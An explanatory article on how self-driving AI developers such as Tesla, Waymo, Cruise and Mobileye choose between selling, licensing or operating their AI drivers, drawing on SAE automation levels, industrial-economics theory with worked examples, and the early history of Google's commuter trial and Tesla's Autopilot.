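# Selling AI as a Product or Using It to Run a Service: Tesla, Cruise and the Business Models of AI Companies

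## Selling an AI driver, licensing it, or running the service

A company that has built a capable AI system can sell it to its users, license it to firms that build it into their own products, or keep it and sell the work it does. Developers of self-driving cars faced this choice earlier than most AI companies and chose differently from one another, so their industry offers unusually good evidence of how each option turns out.

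Companies outside the car industry face the same decision. Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, separate firms that sell AI from firms that use it in their own business. A bank that scores loan applicants with machine learning has to reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators, while a firm that develops and licenses the underlying model worries about the technology and rival models. When one company does both, they add, investors should value the two parts separately because the parts fail for different reasons.

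In the car industry, the AI system is an AI driver, meaning the software, sensors and computer that together drive a vehicle. Tesla, the American electric-car maker, sells driving software to the people who buy its cars. Since June 2025 it has also run a taxi service, which began in Austin, Texas. Cruise, a San Francisco developer that General Motors bought in 2016, kept its AI driver for its own taxi service, which General Motors later closed.

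### One AI driver, sold in three ways

Imagine a developer whose AI driver can carry people around a mid-sized city with nobody at the wheel.

In a product sale, a motorist buys a car with the developer's AI driver installed and decides when to use it, where to go and who comes along. Such sales became possible only recently. On 13 November 2026, Tesla said it was inviting selected customers to buy the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel (Claims Journal, *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use*, 2026). *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) gives the price as $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month. Tesla's terms give buyers less control than car owners are used to. Buyers may not resell the car or carry paying passengers without Tesla's permission, and the car drives only in areas that Tesla has approved.

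Under a licence, another firm pays to put the AI driver into its own product or service. The firm may be a carmaker that sells the car under its own brand, or a taxi company. The developer deals with a few business customers, and they serve the public. The Chinese carmaker XPeng announced a version of this plan in 2026. *两种路线对决！一边生态合作一边自建运营，Robotaxi赛道迎来分水岭* (刘, 2026) reports that XPeng's chairman told his robotaxi staff the company would supply technology to others and not run the service itself. XPeng still planned to start a demonstration service with passengers in Guangzhou in the summer of 2026.

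A developer that runs a service keeps the AI driver and sells rides. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, mainly works this way. According to an article from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, this involves owning the vehicles, managing the service and dealing directly with riders. If Waymo supplied its AI driver to carmakers instead, it would probably need less capital and would take in less revenue, though perhaps at a better profit margin.

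### Driver assistance and driverless operation

An AI driver that needs a human beside it can go into a private car easily enough, but it cannot replace a taxi driver. The difference is usually marked on a six-level scale from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines driving as the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events on it, but not choosing the destination.

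| Level and SAE name | Who drives while the system is on | Who copes if the system fails | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Human; the system either steers or controls speed | Human | Set conditions |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; a human watches the road and supervises | Human | Set conditions |
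| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | A human on standby | Set conditions |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | Set conditions |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The "set conditions" may be a district, a type of road, a speed limit, a time of day or fair weather. Engineers call them the operational design domain.

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1. For business purposes, the term is more useful if it covers Levels 1 to 3, where a human must supervise the system or be ready to take over. Driverless operation in everyday service starts at Level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, offers a simple test for the lower levels: a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving, however much the car helps.

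Two details of the scale matter commercially. First, a level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking. Second, the manufacturer determines the level by defining what the human is supposed to do. A Level 2 label therefore means that the manufacturer has left a human in charge, and does not measure how well the system drives.

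The business is in Levels 2 and 4. According to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's annual report on electric cars, around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 features, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. The most advanced of these systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. American buyers pay extra for them or subscribe, while Chinese carmakers often include them as standard.

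Level 3 has done badly. Mercedes-Benz introduced a Level 3 system in 2021 for dense motorway traffic in good weather, with ten seconds' warning for drivers to take back control, but left it out of its model update in early 2026. At Level 4, the number of robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) worldwide more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000. The IEA does not expect Level 5 soon.

A robotaxi needs Level 4 automation to eliminate the expense of a driver, who accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to the IEA. A taxi firm that installs a Level 2 system still pays the driver, and now pays for the sensors as well. At Level 3, it still has to pay someone to stand by. SAE allows that person to sit in an office and take over by wireless link, but they must be ready to drive the car in virtually real time. At Level 4, the AI driver handles its own failures,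 for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and parking, so the car can collect the next passenger without anyone, on board or in an office, standing by to drive it.

People still provide remote assistance when a car meets a situation it can't handle. In SAE's examples, a human gives the car a new path around roadworks, or confirms that the large object it has stopped for is only an empty bag. The AI driver still does the driving. Since cars need help only occasionally, one assistant can look after several of them. The saving per mile then depends on how often the cars need help and on the taxi's other costs per mile.

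The levels also partly explain who has sold what. Motorists expect to be able to take a car on any road. A Level 2 system can meet that expectation because the human drives whenever the system can't. A Level 4 system that works in only one city is a poor product for someone who also drives elsewhere, but a taxi service can use it because the service can decline trips outside that city.

### The layers of the business

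A taxi driver does more than drive. Wang Haojun, chief financial officer of the Chinese robotaxi developer Pony.ai, told 刘's newspaper that drivers in ordinary ride-hailing also clean and maintain the car, look after the passengers and deal with accidents. When the driver goes, somebody else has to take on that work. A robotaxi business therefore has at least five layers:

- the AI driver;
- the vehicle, which a manufacturer must design, build and fit with sensors;
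- fleet ownership, meaning whoever buys the cars and bears their loss of value;
- depots and remote assistance, where staff charge, clean, repair and inspect the cars, answer calls from stuck vehicles and deal with the police and emergency services;
- the ride app, which finds passengers, sends them a car and takes their money.

In *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, adds financing, insurance, and work with regulators and local communities to the list. Uber hopes to sell most of these things to developers, so it has an incentive to stress how much developers need them. But they are real costs that someone has to pay in any robotaxi service.

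Economists call such layers complementary assets, meaning the things an invention needs around it before it can earn money. A firm that carries out several successive stages itself is vertically integrated, and firms can integrate to different degrees. The owner of an AI driver can take on each of the other four layers or leave it to others, which gives sixteen possible arrangements. More are possible if a layer is divided or the arrangement differs between cities.

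Companies fall at different points in that range. Tesla wants to do everything from building the car to providing the ride. Waymo runs its own app and fleets but does not manufacture cars. Khosrowshahi reported in Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that Waymo cars also carry Uber passengers in Austin and Atlanta. On the same call, he described a partnership in which Nuro provides the software, Lucid builds the car, and Uber supplies the customers and some of the money.

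Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox put its vehicles on Uber for the first time in November 2026. It joined more than 30 other partners there, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026).

According to 刘, mixtures like these are now the most common arrangement. Developers run some operations themselves and rely on a partner's customers and local staff for the rest, which lets them expand faster with less capital. In return, they give the partner a share of each fare and reach those passengers through the partner rather than directly.

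### Capital, liability, data, price and timing

The table below shows the usual position under each business model. It is only a starting point, particularly for licences, where the parties can negotiate almost any of it.

| | Product sale | Licence | Operated service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies capital | The maker pays for development and factories; motorists pay for the cars | The developer pays for development; the licensee or its customers pay for the cars | The operator or a partner pays for the fleet before the first fare |
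| Who bears crash liability | Usually the human driver at Levels 1 and 2; the manufacturer at Level 3 while the system is on; unclear for driverless private cars | Supplier and licensee divide it by contract | Mainly the operator |
| Who receives the driving data | The maker, if the car sends data back | Whichever party secures it in the contract | The operator, from every mile |
| Who sets the price to the user | The maker | The licensee | The operator, or the partner that runs the app |
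| When revenue arrives | At the sale, plus any subscription | As the licensee sells cars or uses the system | Ride by ride, over the life of the car |

The three models differ most in how much capital they require. The IEA puts the cost of a recent Waymo vehicle at around $70,000, so a company running its own service would need about $70 million to buy a thousand robotaxis before it could start carrying passengers in them. A developer that licenses its AI driver doesn't have to buy the vehicles, and if it sells cars, its customers pay for them.

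An operator can also seek outside financing. Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion over the coming years to stakes in other companies, infrastructure and vehicle purchases. Khosrowshahi told investors on Uber's 2025 call that he saw this spending as a way to get the first fleets started. He expects banks and private equity firms to finance the cars once it is clear how much they can earn in a day. Uber would benefit if this forecast came true, but owners of other income-earning equipment do raise money this way.

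Liability is the least settled row in the table. SAE describes its levels of automation as technical rather than legal, so a car's level does not by itself determine who is liable. The IEA notes that at Level 3 the manufacturer is legally responsible while the system is on. Yet Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, even though the car has no steering wheel, and Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover them or how Tesla and the owner would share liability after a crash. A company that owns the car, supplies the AI driver and sells the ride has less room to dispute its liability. When three companies divide those roles, they have to settle among themselves who is liable.

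The operator has the simplest way to get driving data. It runs its cars as one fleet, monitors them continuously and uses what it sees to improve the software. Developers without a large fleet have to get their data elsewhere, and Uber is responding to that need by putting hundreds of sensor-equipped vehicles on the road to collect driving data for its partners.

An operator can also set its prices by what riders in each city will pay. Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026) estimated that robotaxi trips in San Francisco generally cost at least 15% more than the same trip on UberX, its standard service, while those in Los Angeles cost about 20% less. These are a competitor's estimates, but the gap between the two cities is wide. A carmaker cannot easily charge more to buyers who will use the car more. A licensor has even less control over the price riders pay, because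 the licensee sets it and adds its own margin to the licensor's, a problem known as double markup.

Wang says that in the robotaxi business every kilometre earns money, whereas a carmaker traditionally gets paid once. Subscriptions reduce this difference. Somebody who keeps a Cybercab for five years at the current terms will pay $17,940 in monthly fees on top of the $29,990 price, so Tesla will receive more than a third of its revenue from that car after the sale. Tesla will spend some of the fees on tyres, windscreens and routine maintenance, which the subscription also covers.

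## What economists knew about selling versus operating before driverless cars

Long before driverless taxis existed, economists had worked out most of the reasons an inventor might sell an invention, license it or keep it. They were thinking of chemical processes, drugs and office machines. Their theories don't give a single answer, but each links the choice to facts about costs, contracts and competitors that an outsider can check.

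### Why know-how is hard to sell

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information and saw two obstacles to selling it. Buyers cannot judge what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The first buyer can also copy it at little or no cost, so the inventor's monopoly may not outlast the first sale.

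An inventor can avoid both problems by keeping the information and using it. But Arrow warned that the inventor may be worse at using it than other firms. Patents help only partly, because using an invention reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next job.

An AI driver is easier to sell than a secret formula because its developer can give a customer a ride without showing any code, and can deliver the software inside a locked computer. But a customer can't learn from a few smooth rides how often the system will crash over millions of miles, so the developer may still fail to convince anyone of its value.

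Arrow was more hopeful about licensing where the law protects the inventor. He showed that if many firms compete to use the invention, the inventor can earn as much as a monopolist would by charging the right royalty.

### A worked example

Suppose riders in a city will take Q rides a day at a price of P = 100 − Q, so a price of 70 sells 30 rides. An inventor with a working AI driver can run the taxis at a cost of 40 a ride. A specialist with years of experience running fleets could do it for 20. These figures leave out the cost of depots and other capital for now.

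| Arrangement | Price | Rides | Inventor earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor operates | 70 | 30 | 900 | 0 |
| Royalty per ride, one specialist | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Lump sum, one specialist | 60 | 40 | Up to 1,600 | The remainder |
| Royalty per ride, competing specialists | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |

If the inventor operates the service, its profit is (P − 40)Q, or (60 − Q)Q. Profit is highest at 30 rides, where the inventor makes 30 per ride and 900 in total.

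Under a licence with a royalty of r per ride, the specialist's cost per ride rises to 20 + r. The specialist maximises its profit by offering (80 − r)/2 rides, so the inventor collects r(80 − r)/2. This royalty income peaks at 800, when r is 40. Riders then pay 80, which is 10 more than the inventor would have charged, even though the specialist's costs before the royalty are half the inventor's.

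The double markup causes this odd result. The inventor adds 40 to the cost of a ride, the specialist adds another 20, and each ignores the sales the other loses because of its markup. Together they earn 1,200, while a single firm with the specialist's costs would earn 1,600.

A lump-sum fee solves the problem. The specialist owes nothing per ride, so it charges 60, sells 40 rides and makes 1,600 before the fee, which is the most it would pay. The actual fee depends on bargaining. Without a deal, the inventor can make 900 alone and the specialist gets nothing. A deal therefore adds 700, and an even split of that gain would give the inventor 1,250.

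Competition among specialists also solves this problem, as Arrow argued. Rival operators push the price down to their cost of 20 plus the royalty, so there is no second margin. A royalty of 40 then brings in 1,600, compared with 800 from a single specialist.

Capital costs can make licensing more profitable than operating for the inventor. If the inventor has to spend more than 100 on depots and equipment, its operating profit drops below the 800 it could get from the royalty. With a capital cost of 150, it would make only 750. The specialist may already have depots, but licensing is still more profitable for the inventor if the specialist has to build them. At a royalty of 40, the specialist has 400 of profit to spend on them, and the inventor can lower the royalty if that isn't enough. At a capital cost of 900, the inventor would earn nothing by operating, but a royalty of 20 would let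 the specialist cover that cost and pay the inventor 600.

The first ranking was close in any case. If the specialist's cost were 15 a ride instead of 20, the royalty would earn 903, more than operating would earn even with no capital cost.

Competition from cheap human-driven taxis hurts an inventor that runs its own service inefficiently much more than one that licenses to an efficient operator. Arrow noted that an inventor cannot set a royalty so high that firms would do better with the old method. Suppose taxis with human drivers charge 50, and riders will take the driverless car if it costs no more. An inventor that runs its own service now sells 50 rides at a margin of 10 and earns 500. If it licenses to the specialist instead, the specialist also has to charge 50, so it can't add a large markup, and the inventor can collect a royalty of nearly 30 on each of the 50 rides, or almost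 1,500 in total.

### Paying for quality that nobody has proved

Some companies use royalties despite the large advantages of a lump sum, because a lump sum requires the specialist to pay before it knows whether the AI driver works.

Suppose the inventor is certain that the system works, but the specialist puts the chance at only 50% and thinks a system that failed would be worthless. The specialist will offer at most 800, half of the 1,600 it would make from a working system. The inventor would earn 900 by running the service itself, so it would accept a lump sum only if the specialist put the chance of success above 56%.

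A royalty partly gets around the disagreement because the specialist pays only when it sells a ride. The inventor still expects to earn its 800 however doubtful the specialist is, as long as the specialist can start without spending much. The royalty works like a warranty, but it leads to a double markup.

It follows from Arrow's discussion of risk that a lump sum paid in advance also weakens a developer's motive to improve its software, just as fire insurance weakens an owner's motive to prevent fires. This matters for an AI driver, which needs new software whenever roads, laws or vehicles change. The buyer and developer can combine a smaller initial payment with later payments that depend on results, if they can agree on how to measure results.

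### Depots, factories and the right to decide

The specialist's lower costs have so far been taken as given. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) sought to explain where such advantages come from and why innovators often earn little from their inventions while imitators and customers do well. He argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits may go to whoever owns the complementary assets. An innovator may therefore need to secure some of those assets before its rivals catch up.

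*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* sets out the same framework in three parts: how well the innovator can protect its invention, whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, and who holds the complementary assets. Applied to taxis, the framework predicts that if five developers have equally good AI drivers, a company with millions of riders can play them off against one another. If only one developer has an AI driver that works, the ride apps and depot owners have to compete for its business.

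Under Teece's argument, an innovator can still rely on other companies for some of what it needs. Plenty of companies can wash and charge a car, so a developer can hire one and replace it if it raises its price. A factory line built around one developer's sensors is harder to replace, but owning it is risky while designs are still changing.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain more exactly when to own an asset and when to rely on a contract. No contract can cover every future decision, and whoever owns the asset makes the decisions that the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart call this power residual control. In their example, a publisher unexpectedly wants another print run. If the contract doesn't cover this, the owner of the printing press decides.

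In Grossman and Hart's model, two firms sign a contract and invest in working together. Later they find out what needs doing and bargain over it. By assumption, this bargaining costs nothing and both sides know the same facts, so the firms always make the sensible decision. But the owner of the asset gets a larger share of the gains, and both firms foresee this when they decide how much to invest.

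Suppose a developer could spend 30 adapting its AI driver to a particular car, which would raise the joint profit by 50. If a separate carmaker will later bargain for half of the gain, the developer expects only 25 and won't invest. If the developer owned the car factory, it could keep all 50 and would go ahead. But the factory's managers may also have an idea that costs 30 and is worth 50. Once they have lost control of the factory, they can expect little reward for the idea, so they wouldn't pursue it.

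If each idea costs only 20, two separate firms would carry out both, because each firm expects 25 in return. Under common ownership, only the owner's idea goes ahead. Grossman and Hart show more generally that one firm should own both sets of assets if its own investment matters much more than the other's, and that the firms should stay separate if both investments matter. They add that an owner with too much control may even invest too much.

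Grossman and Hart tested the idea against the American insurance industry, where the important asset is the list of clients. Some agents own their lists and can move clients to another insurer, while others work from lists that belong to the insurer. Grossman and Hart expected agents to own the list where their efforts after the sale, such as settling a claim quickly, decide whether the client renews. Renewals depend more on such efforts in property and casualty insurance than in life insurance. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, compared with about 12% in life insurance.

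Those figures fit the theory but don't prove it. Howard Marvel, another economist, had already offered a different explanation, that insurers that advertise heavily restrict their agents to stop them from taking the resulting customers to a cheaper insurer. Both explanations apply to taxis, where the ride app holds the list of passengers. A developer that depends on another company's app is like an insurer whose agents own the customer list.

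### When a licensee becomes a competitor

The worked example assumed that the inventor either licenses its AI driver or runs taxis, but a company may want to do both. Its licensees then take some of its passengers. *Licensing the Market for Technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 1999; journal version 2003) weighs two effects of licensing against each other. The revenue effect is the money the licensee pays, and rent dissipation is the profit the licensor loses by creating another competitor.

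The same demand curve shows how the balance works. We assume that each ride costs every operator 20, that each operator chooses how many rides to offer given how many the others offer, and that the licensor collects all of its licensee's profit in a lump sum.

A company with the only AI driver earns 1,600 as a monopolist. If it licenses one competitor, each of them makes about 711. The licensor ends up with both profits, a total of 1,422, so it is better off refusing.

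Now suppose two companies have equally good AI drivers and each earns 711. If one of them licenses its driver to a third operator, each of the three operators makes 400. The licensor collects 800, from its own service and its licensee's, while the other company drops from 711 to 400. The licensor gains because much of the loss from the added competition falls on its rival. The rival's best reply is to grant a licence as well, which creates a fourth operator and cuts each operator's profit to 256. Both developers then collect 512, less than the 711 they would earn if neither licensed, but neither can trust the other to hold back.

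Arora and Fosfuri therefore expect a company with several close competitors to license more readily than a monopolist. They also expect more licensing when contracts are cheap to write and when the licensor can bargain for a large share of the profit. Research laboratories that sell no product of their own have the least to lose from licensing.

Differences between products make licensing less attractive. If riders see a clear difference between two AI drivers, a licensee with the same system competes mainly with its own licensor, which then bears most of the loss from the added competition. Arora and Fosfuri report that chemical companies license widely in fairly uniform products such as petrochemicals and paper, and much less in pharmaceuticals. This matches their prediction, though the evidence comes from a single industry.

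Companies have had different results from licensing their technology. Texas Instruments earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its total net income over those years. Union Carbide licensed its process for making plastics so freely that critics accused it of damaging profits across the industry, including its own.

Large companies may also turn down profitable licensing deals. *Managing Licensing in a Market for Technology*, by Arora, Fosfuri and Roende, compares companies that leave licensing to the business unit using a technology with companies that decide centrally. The unit knows more about who might want a licence, but its managers are rewarded mostly for sales of their own product, so they pass up good opportunities. A taxi division inside a larger company could easily have the same bias against supplying other taxi firms.

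### Joining established firms or competing with them

Most start-ups have to decide whether to compete with established companies or work with one. Belleflamme (2012), in *Commercialization strategies for start-ups*, summarises a 2003 paper on this decision by the economists Joshua Gans and Scott Stern. An established company may already have the factories and customers the start-up needs, but it is also the one best placed to copy the invention and do without the start-up.

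Without that danger, the two would usually have good reason to cooperate. On the same demand curve, two competing operators with costs of 20 make a combined profit of 1,422, while a single operator makes 1,600. Cooperating therefore gives them another 178 to share, plus whatever the start-up saves by not building its own depots. Riders lose out because the price rises from about 47 to 60. Gans and Stern's approach implies that when a start-up competes with an established firm, the market for its idea has probably failed in some way.

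Gans and Stern sort start-ups by whether they can stop the established firm from using their invention and whether the established firm's assets add much to the invention's value. AcaWiki's *The product market and the market for "ideas"* describes the four resulting environments. *Competing for the Market and the Market for Ideas* (Stern and Gans, 2009) gives the share of start-ups that cooperated in each, using a survey the pair published with David Hsu in 2002.

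| | Established firm's assets add little | Established firm's assets add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up can't block imitation | Attacker's advantage: 14% cooperated | Trade based on reputation: 30% cooperated |
| Start-up can block imitation | Greenfield competition: 34% cooperated | Ideas factory: 56% cooperated |

New makers of computer disk drives were typical attackers. They pioneered each new generation of drives and sold them in competition with the old leaders. Biotechnology companies were closer to ideas factories. They held patents, and they made deals with big drug companies, which had the money and experience to get a medicine through trials. A start-up that needs a partner but can't protect its idea well has to rely on the partner's reputation. If a company like Cisco, which has bought many start-ups, cheated one, fewer would be willing to talk to it.

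The survey covered 118 projects in biotechnology, software, industrial machinery, electronics and instruments. Some of the companies had backing from venture capitalists, and others had research grants from the American government. Gans, Hsu and Stern counted a start-up as cooperating if it earned money by licensing or selling its intellectual property, or if another company had bought it. Just over a third had done so. The share was more than half in biotechnology and a little over a fifth in industrial machinery.

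With other factors held at their averages, having at least one patent raised the probability of cooperation by 23 percentage points. Finding it costly to obtain complementary assets raised it by about 18 points. Venture capital backing raised it by 17 points, perhaps because venture capitalists can introduce a start-up to possible partners, but this result weakened when the researchers controlled for company size and industry.

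The patent result is the more convincing of the first two. The researchers measured access to assets by asking executives how important it was to control things like manufacturing and distribution, and took a top score to mean that the start-up could obtain the asset at a reasonable cost. But an executive whose company has just built a factory is likely to call factories important, whatever the reason for building it. The sample also included only projects that had reached the market, so it left out start-ups that closed after failing to find a partner.

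Stern and Gans also report that licensing rises sharply once the patent office has allowed a patent, which strengthens the case that the patent itself leads to licensing.

The study also treats a licence and a takeover as the same outcome, which limits what it can show about the choice between licensing and operating. General Motors' purchase of Cruise would have counted as cooperation, even though Cruise went on to run its own taxis. Takeovers had become very common by then. Acquisitions of American start-ups with venture capital rose from 17 in 1991 to 340 in 2006, while stock-market listings fell from 156 to 57.

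### Selling a machine or renting it out

A company that sells a lasting product directly to users competes with everything it has already sold. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, imagined one person who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at a high price, the owner would be tempted to sell more at a lower price. Buyers would expect this and wait. Coase concluded that the owner might have to sell at close to the competitive price from the start.

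Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) showed why renting avoids the problem. Suppose a machine lasts two periods and costs nothing to make. In each period, customers will use Q machines if the price of using one for that period is 100 − Q, and nobody discounts future money.

A company that rents out its machines charges 50 in each period and rents out 50 of them. It earns 2,500 twice, or 5,000.

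A company that sells would like to do equally well by selling 50 machines for 100 each, a price that covers two periods of use. But after the first period, other customers would still want a machine, and the company could sell 25 more at 25 each. Buyers who expect this will pay only 75 in the first period, which is 50 for the use they get now plus the 25 a machine will cost later. The company would then take 3,750 in the first period and 625 in the second, or 4,375 in total.

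It can do slightly better by selling fewer machines at first. If it sells Q₁ machines in the first period, its best second-period price is (100 − Q₁)/2, so early buyers will pay (100 − Q₁) + (100 − Q₁)/2. Total revenue is highest when Q₁ is 40. The company then sells 40 machines at 90 each and, in the second period, 30 more at 30 each, earning 3,600 + 900 = 4,500. This is 500 less than it would earn by renting, purely because customers know it will cut its price.

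The gap disappears if the company can commit to not selling more machines later. It could sign an enforceable promise to make only 50 machines, or promise to refund early buyers the amount of any later price cut. Someone who paid 100 has in effect paid 50 for the second period. If the company then sold 25 more machines at 25, it would take in 625 but owe its first 50 customers 25 each, or 1,250. It would therefore not cut the price, and because customers would know that, it would earn the full 5,000.

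Other economists also found that the problem is less severe when the product wears out, when new customers keep arriving or when extra production is expensive. All three are true of cars. They are less true of the software inside a car, because another copy costs almost nothing. Software buyers may wait for a better version as well as a lower price.

The number of buyers matters too. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, assumed a finite number of buyers instead of the usual infinite number of small ones, and found that none of the main conclusions held, including that renting is always better than selling. A seller with only a few large customers can see who hasn't bought yet and keep the price high until the keenest one buys. Taxi fleets would be customers of this kind, while motorists are closer to the many small buyers Coase assumed.

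Competition can also make selling worthwhile. In *Concurrent Renting and Selling in a Durable-Goods Monopoly under Threat of Entry*, Bucovetsky and Chilton (1986) found that a monopolist who expects a rival should rent to some customers and sell to others. Selling leaves fewer customers who might switch to the rival, because those who already own a machine don't need another.

The answer changes again when a manufacturer has to rely on dealers. *Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* shows that such a manufacturer does better with a dealer who sells the product than with one who rents it out. The advantage Bulow found in renting applies to a company that rents directly to its users.

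Xerox is the best-known example of a company that rented out its product. When it introduced the 914 office copier in 1959, it leased the machine for a monthly fee that covered a set number of copies, and charged for each extra copy. Offices could try an unfamiliar machine without buying it. Heavy users also paid more than light users, which would not have happened with a single sale price. But Xerox had to pay for the machines first and recover the money gradually from fees.

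By leasing, Xerox also avoided competing with its own second-hand copiers, as Coase's theory would recommend. But the same lease dealt with unproven quality and uneven use, so we can't tell from Xerox's success how much Coase's problem mattered. A robotaxi service combines the same features, but charges by the mile instead of by the copy. A company that sells its cars can try to get some of these features by contract, as Tesla does when it restricts what Cybercab owners may do with their cars.

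### Conditions that favour each model

These theories give a set of conditions to check against the record of any particular company.

A product sale should do better when:

- buyers can judge the quality before they pay, or the seller offers a warranty that would cost it dearly if the product failed;
- the seller has kept its price steady in the past, or has promised refunds if it cuts the price;
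- the owner's care and knowledge add more value than central management of a fleet would;
- a competitor is about to enter the market, and customers who buy now will be out of its reach;
- the company depends on dealers to reach its customers.

A licence should do better when:

- another firm can run the service much more cheaply, or already has the depots, vehicles and customers;
- patents or technical locks stop the licensee from copying the invention;
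- several licensees compete with one another, or both sides trust the evidence of quality enough to agree on a lump sum;
- the developer has no service of its own to protect, or its rivals are already granting licences for something similar;
- both partners have to keep investing, so that neither should control the other.

An operated service should do better when:

- outsiders doubt that the AI works, and the developer has good private evidence that it does;
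- potential partners could copy the invention after a close look at it;
- the developer can raise the capital, and its full cost per ride is close to a specialist's;
- the work keeps raising decisions that no contract foresaw, and the developer's own investment matters most;
- customers differ widely in how much they use the service, so charging by use brings in more than a single price;
- buyers of a lasting product would hold back because they expect a cheaper or better one soon.

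## 2009–2016: the first companies choose between driver assistance and driverless taxis

The first developers of AI drivers had to choose a business model years before their systems could drive without a human driver. Driver assistance for highways looked like the quickest way to earn money, and Google, Mobileye, Tesla and Cruise all worked on it. By 2016, Google and Cruise had dropped it to focus on driverless cars.

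### Google's trial on commuters

Google began its self-driving project in 2009. According to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, John Krafcik, who later ran the project under its new name, Waymo, said Google had seen highway assistance as a fast route to market. Crider (2020), citing a video of Krafcik, reported that Google called the planned product Autopilot.

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in autumn 2012 in which Google employees volunteered to use the system on their way to work. They drove a Lexus to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was filming them. Krafcik said they could take their hands off the wheel, but Google would take the car away from anyone who stopped watching the road.

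The volunteers liked the system. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the volunteers soon stopped paying attention to the road. While the car was doing 65 miles an hour, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others napped or put on make-up.

Google considered ways to keep drivers alert, but it faced what engineers call the handoff problem. A driver who has stopped watching the road needs time to take control and then to work out what is happening. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute found that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers roughly 480 to 760 feet in that time. In a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, some people took as long as 17 seconds.

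A better system doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because drivers have less reason to watch a system that rarely fails. The maker of such a product depends on buyers to pay attention. Google could take a car back from an employee, but it would have had less power over a customer who owned one. Google decided to build cars that could complete a whole trip without human help.

The evidence from the trial is thin. Google's post doesn't say how many drivers were inattentive or compare them with ordinary drivers, and Google published it three years later to explain a decision it had already made. Google also wanted full autonomy for another reason, to serve people who cannot drive. Still, the volunteers worked for Google and knew about the camera, so there was little reason to expect ordinary buyers to be more careful.

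### A supplier's income from each car

Mobileye, an Israeli company founded in 1999, sold carmakers one part of an AI driver. Its software ran on its own chip, the EyeQ, and picked out lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Carmakers used it for functions such as lane warnings and automatic braking.

Mobileye's *Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2014), which it prepared before selling shares to the public, describes how this business worked. After a carmaker chose Mobileye's technology for a particular model, Mobileye spent one to three years adapting and testing it. The carmaker often paid part of the cost, even if the project failed, and Mobileye kept all the rights to the work. Once production began, a parts supplier bought Mobileye's chips, built them into a finished camera system and sold that to the carmaker.

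Mobileye therefore earned something like a royalty on every car. The price depended mainly on how many functions the carmaker wanted. In the second quarter of 2016, the company sold 1.409 million chips at an average of $44.50 each (Mobileye, 2016), or about $63 million in total. Equipment for vehicles already on the road brought in another $19 million.

This business needed little capital. In 2013, Mobileye had revenue of $81.2 million and spent $2.6 million on equipment and other capital items, because STMicroelectronics made its chips. Carmakers reimbursed about $10.5 million of the $32.8 million Mobileye spent on research and development. Mobileye kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales to carmakers after paying for the chips and other direct costs.

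Mobileye also offered its chips to several parts suppliers that were bidding for the same contract. This helped Mobileye, probably because competition among the suppliers limited the margin each could add, as in Arrow's argument about competing licensees. Once a carmaker had chosen Mobileye for a model, a competitor had little chance of replacing it before the next redesign.

The drawback was that Mobileye depended on its customers' decisions. A car model might sell badly, or a carmaker might cancel it after Mobileye had done the work. Mobileye also warned investors that carmakers were increasingly asking suppliers to share the cost of recalls and lawsuits. Its product liability insurance covered up to $30 million in total, and it could not be sure this would be enough.

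### Autopilot and the break with Mobileye

Tesla used Mobileye's chip in Autopilot, the driver-assistance option on its cars, so it could sell highway assistance without first developing every part of it. The system combined Mobileye's image processing with radar, ultrasonic sensors and satellite navigation. In October 2015, Tesla introduced Autopilot's steering features through a software upgrade. Such upgrades let it improve the product after customers had bought their cars.

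The driver still had to supervise Autopilot. On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Model S hit a lorry while Autopilot was on. NHTSA opened an investigation. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, refused to switch Autopilot off and said Tesla would teach customers how to use it. In September, he announced an update that would temporarily lock drivers out of Autopilot if they ignored warnings to take back control. Drivers could still take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes when following another car at highway speed.

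Faced with the same weakness in human drivers, Google gave up on its driver-assistance product, while Tesla kept selling its own and tightened the rules for using it.

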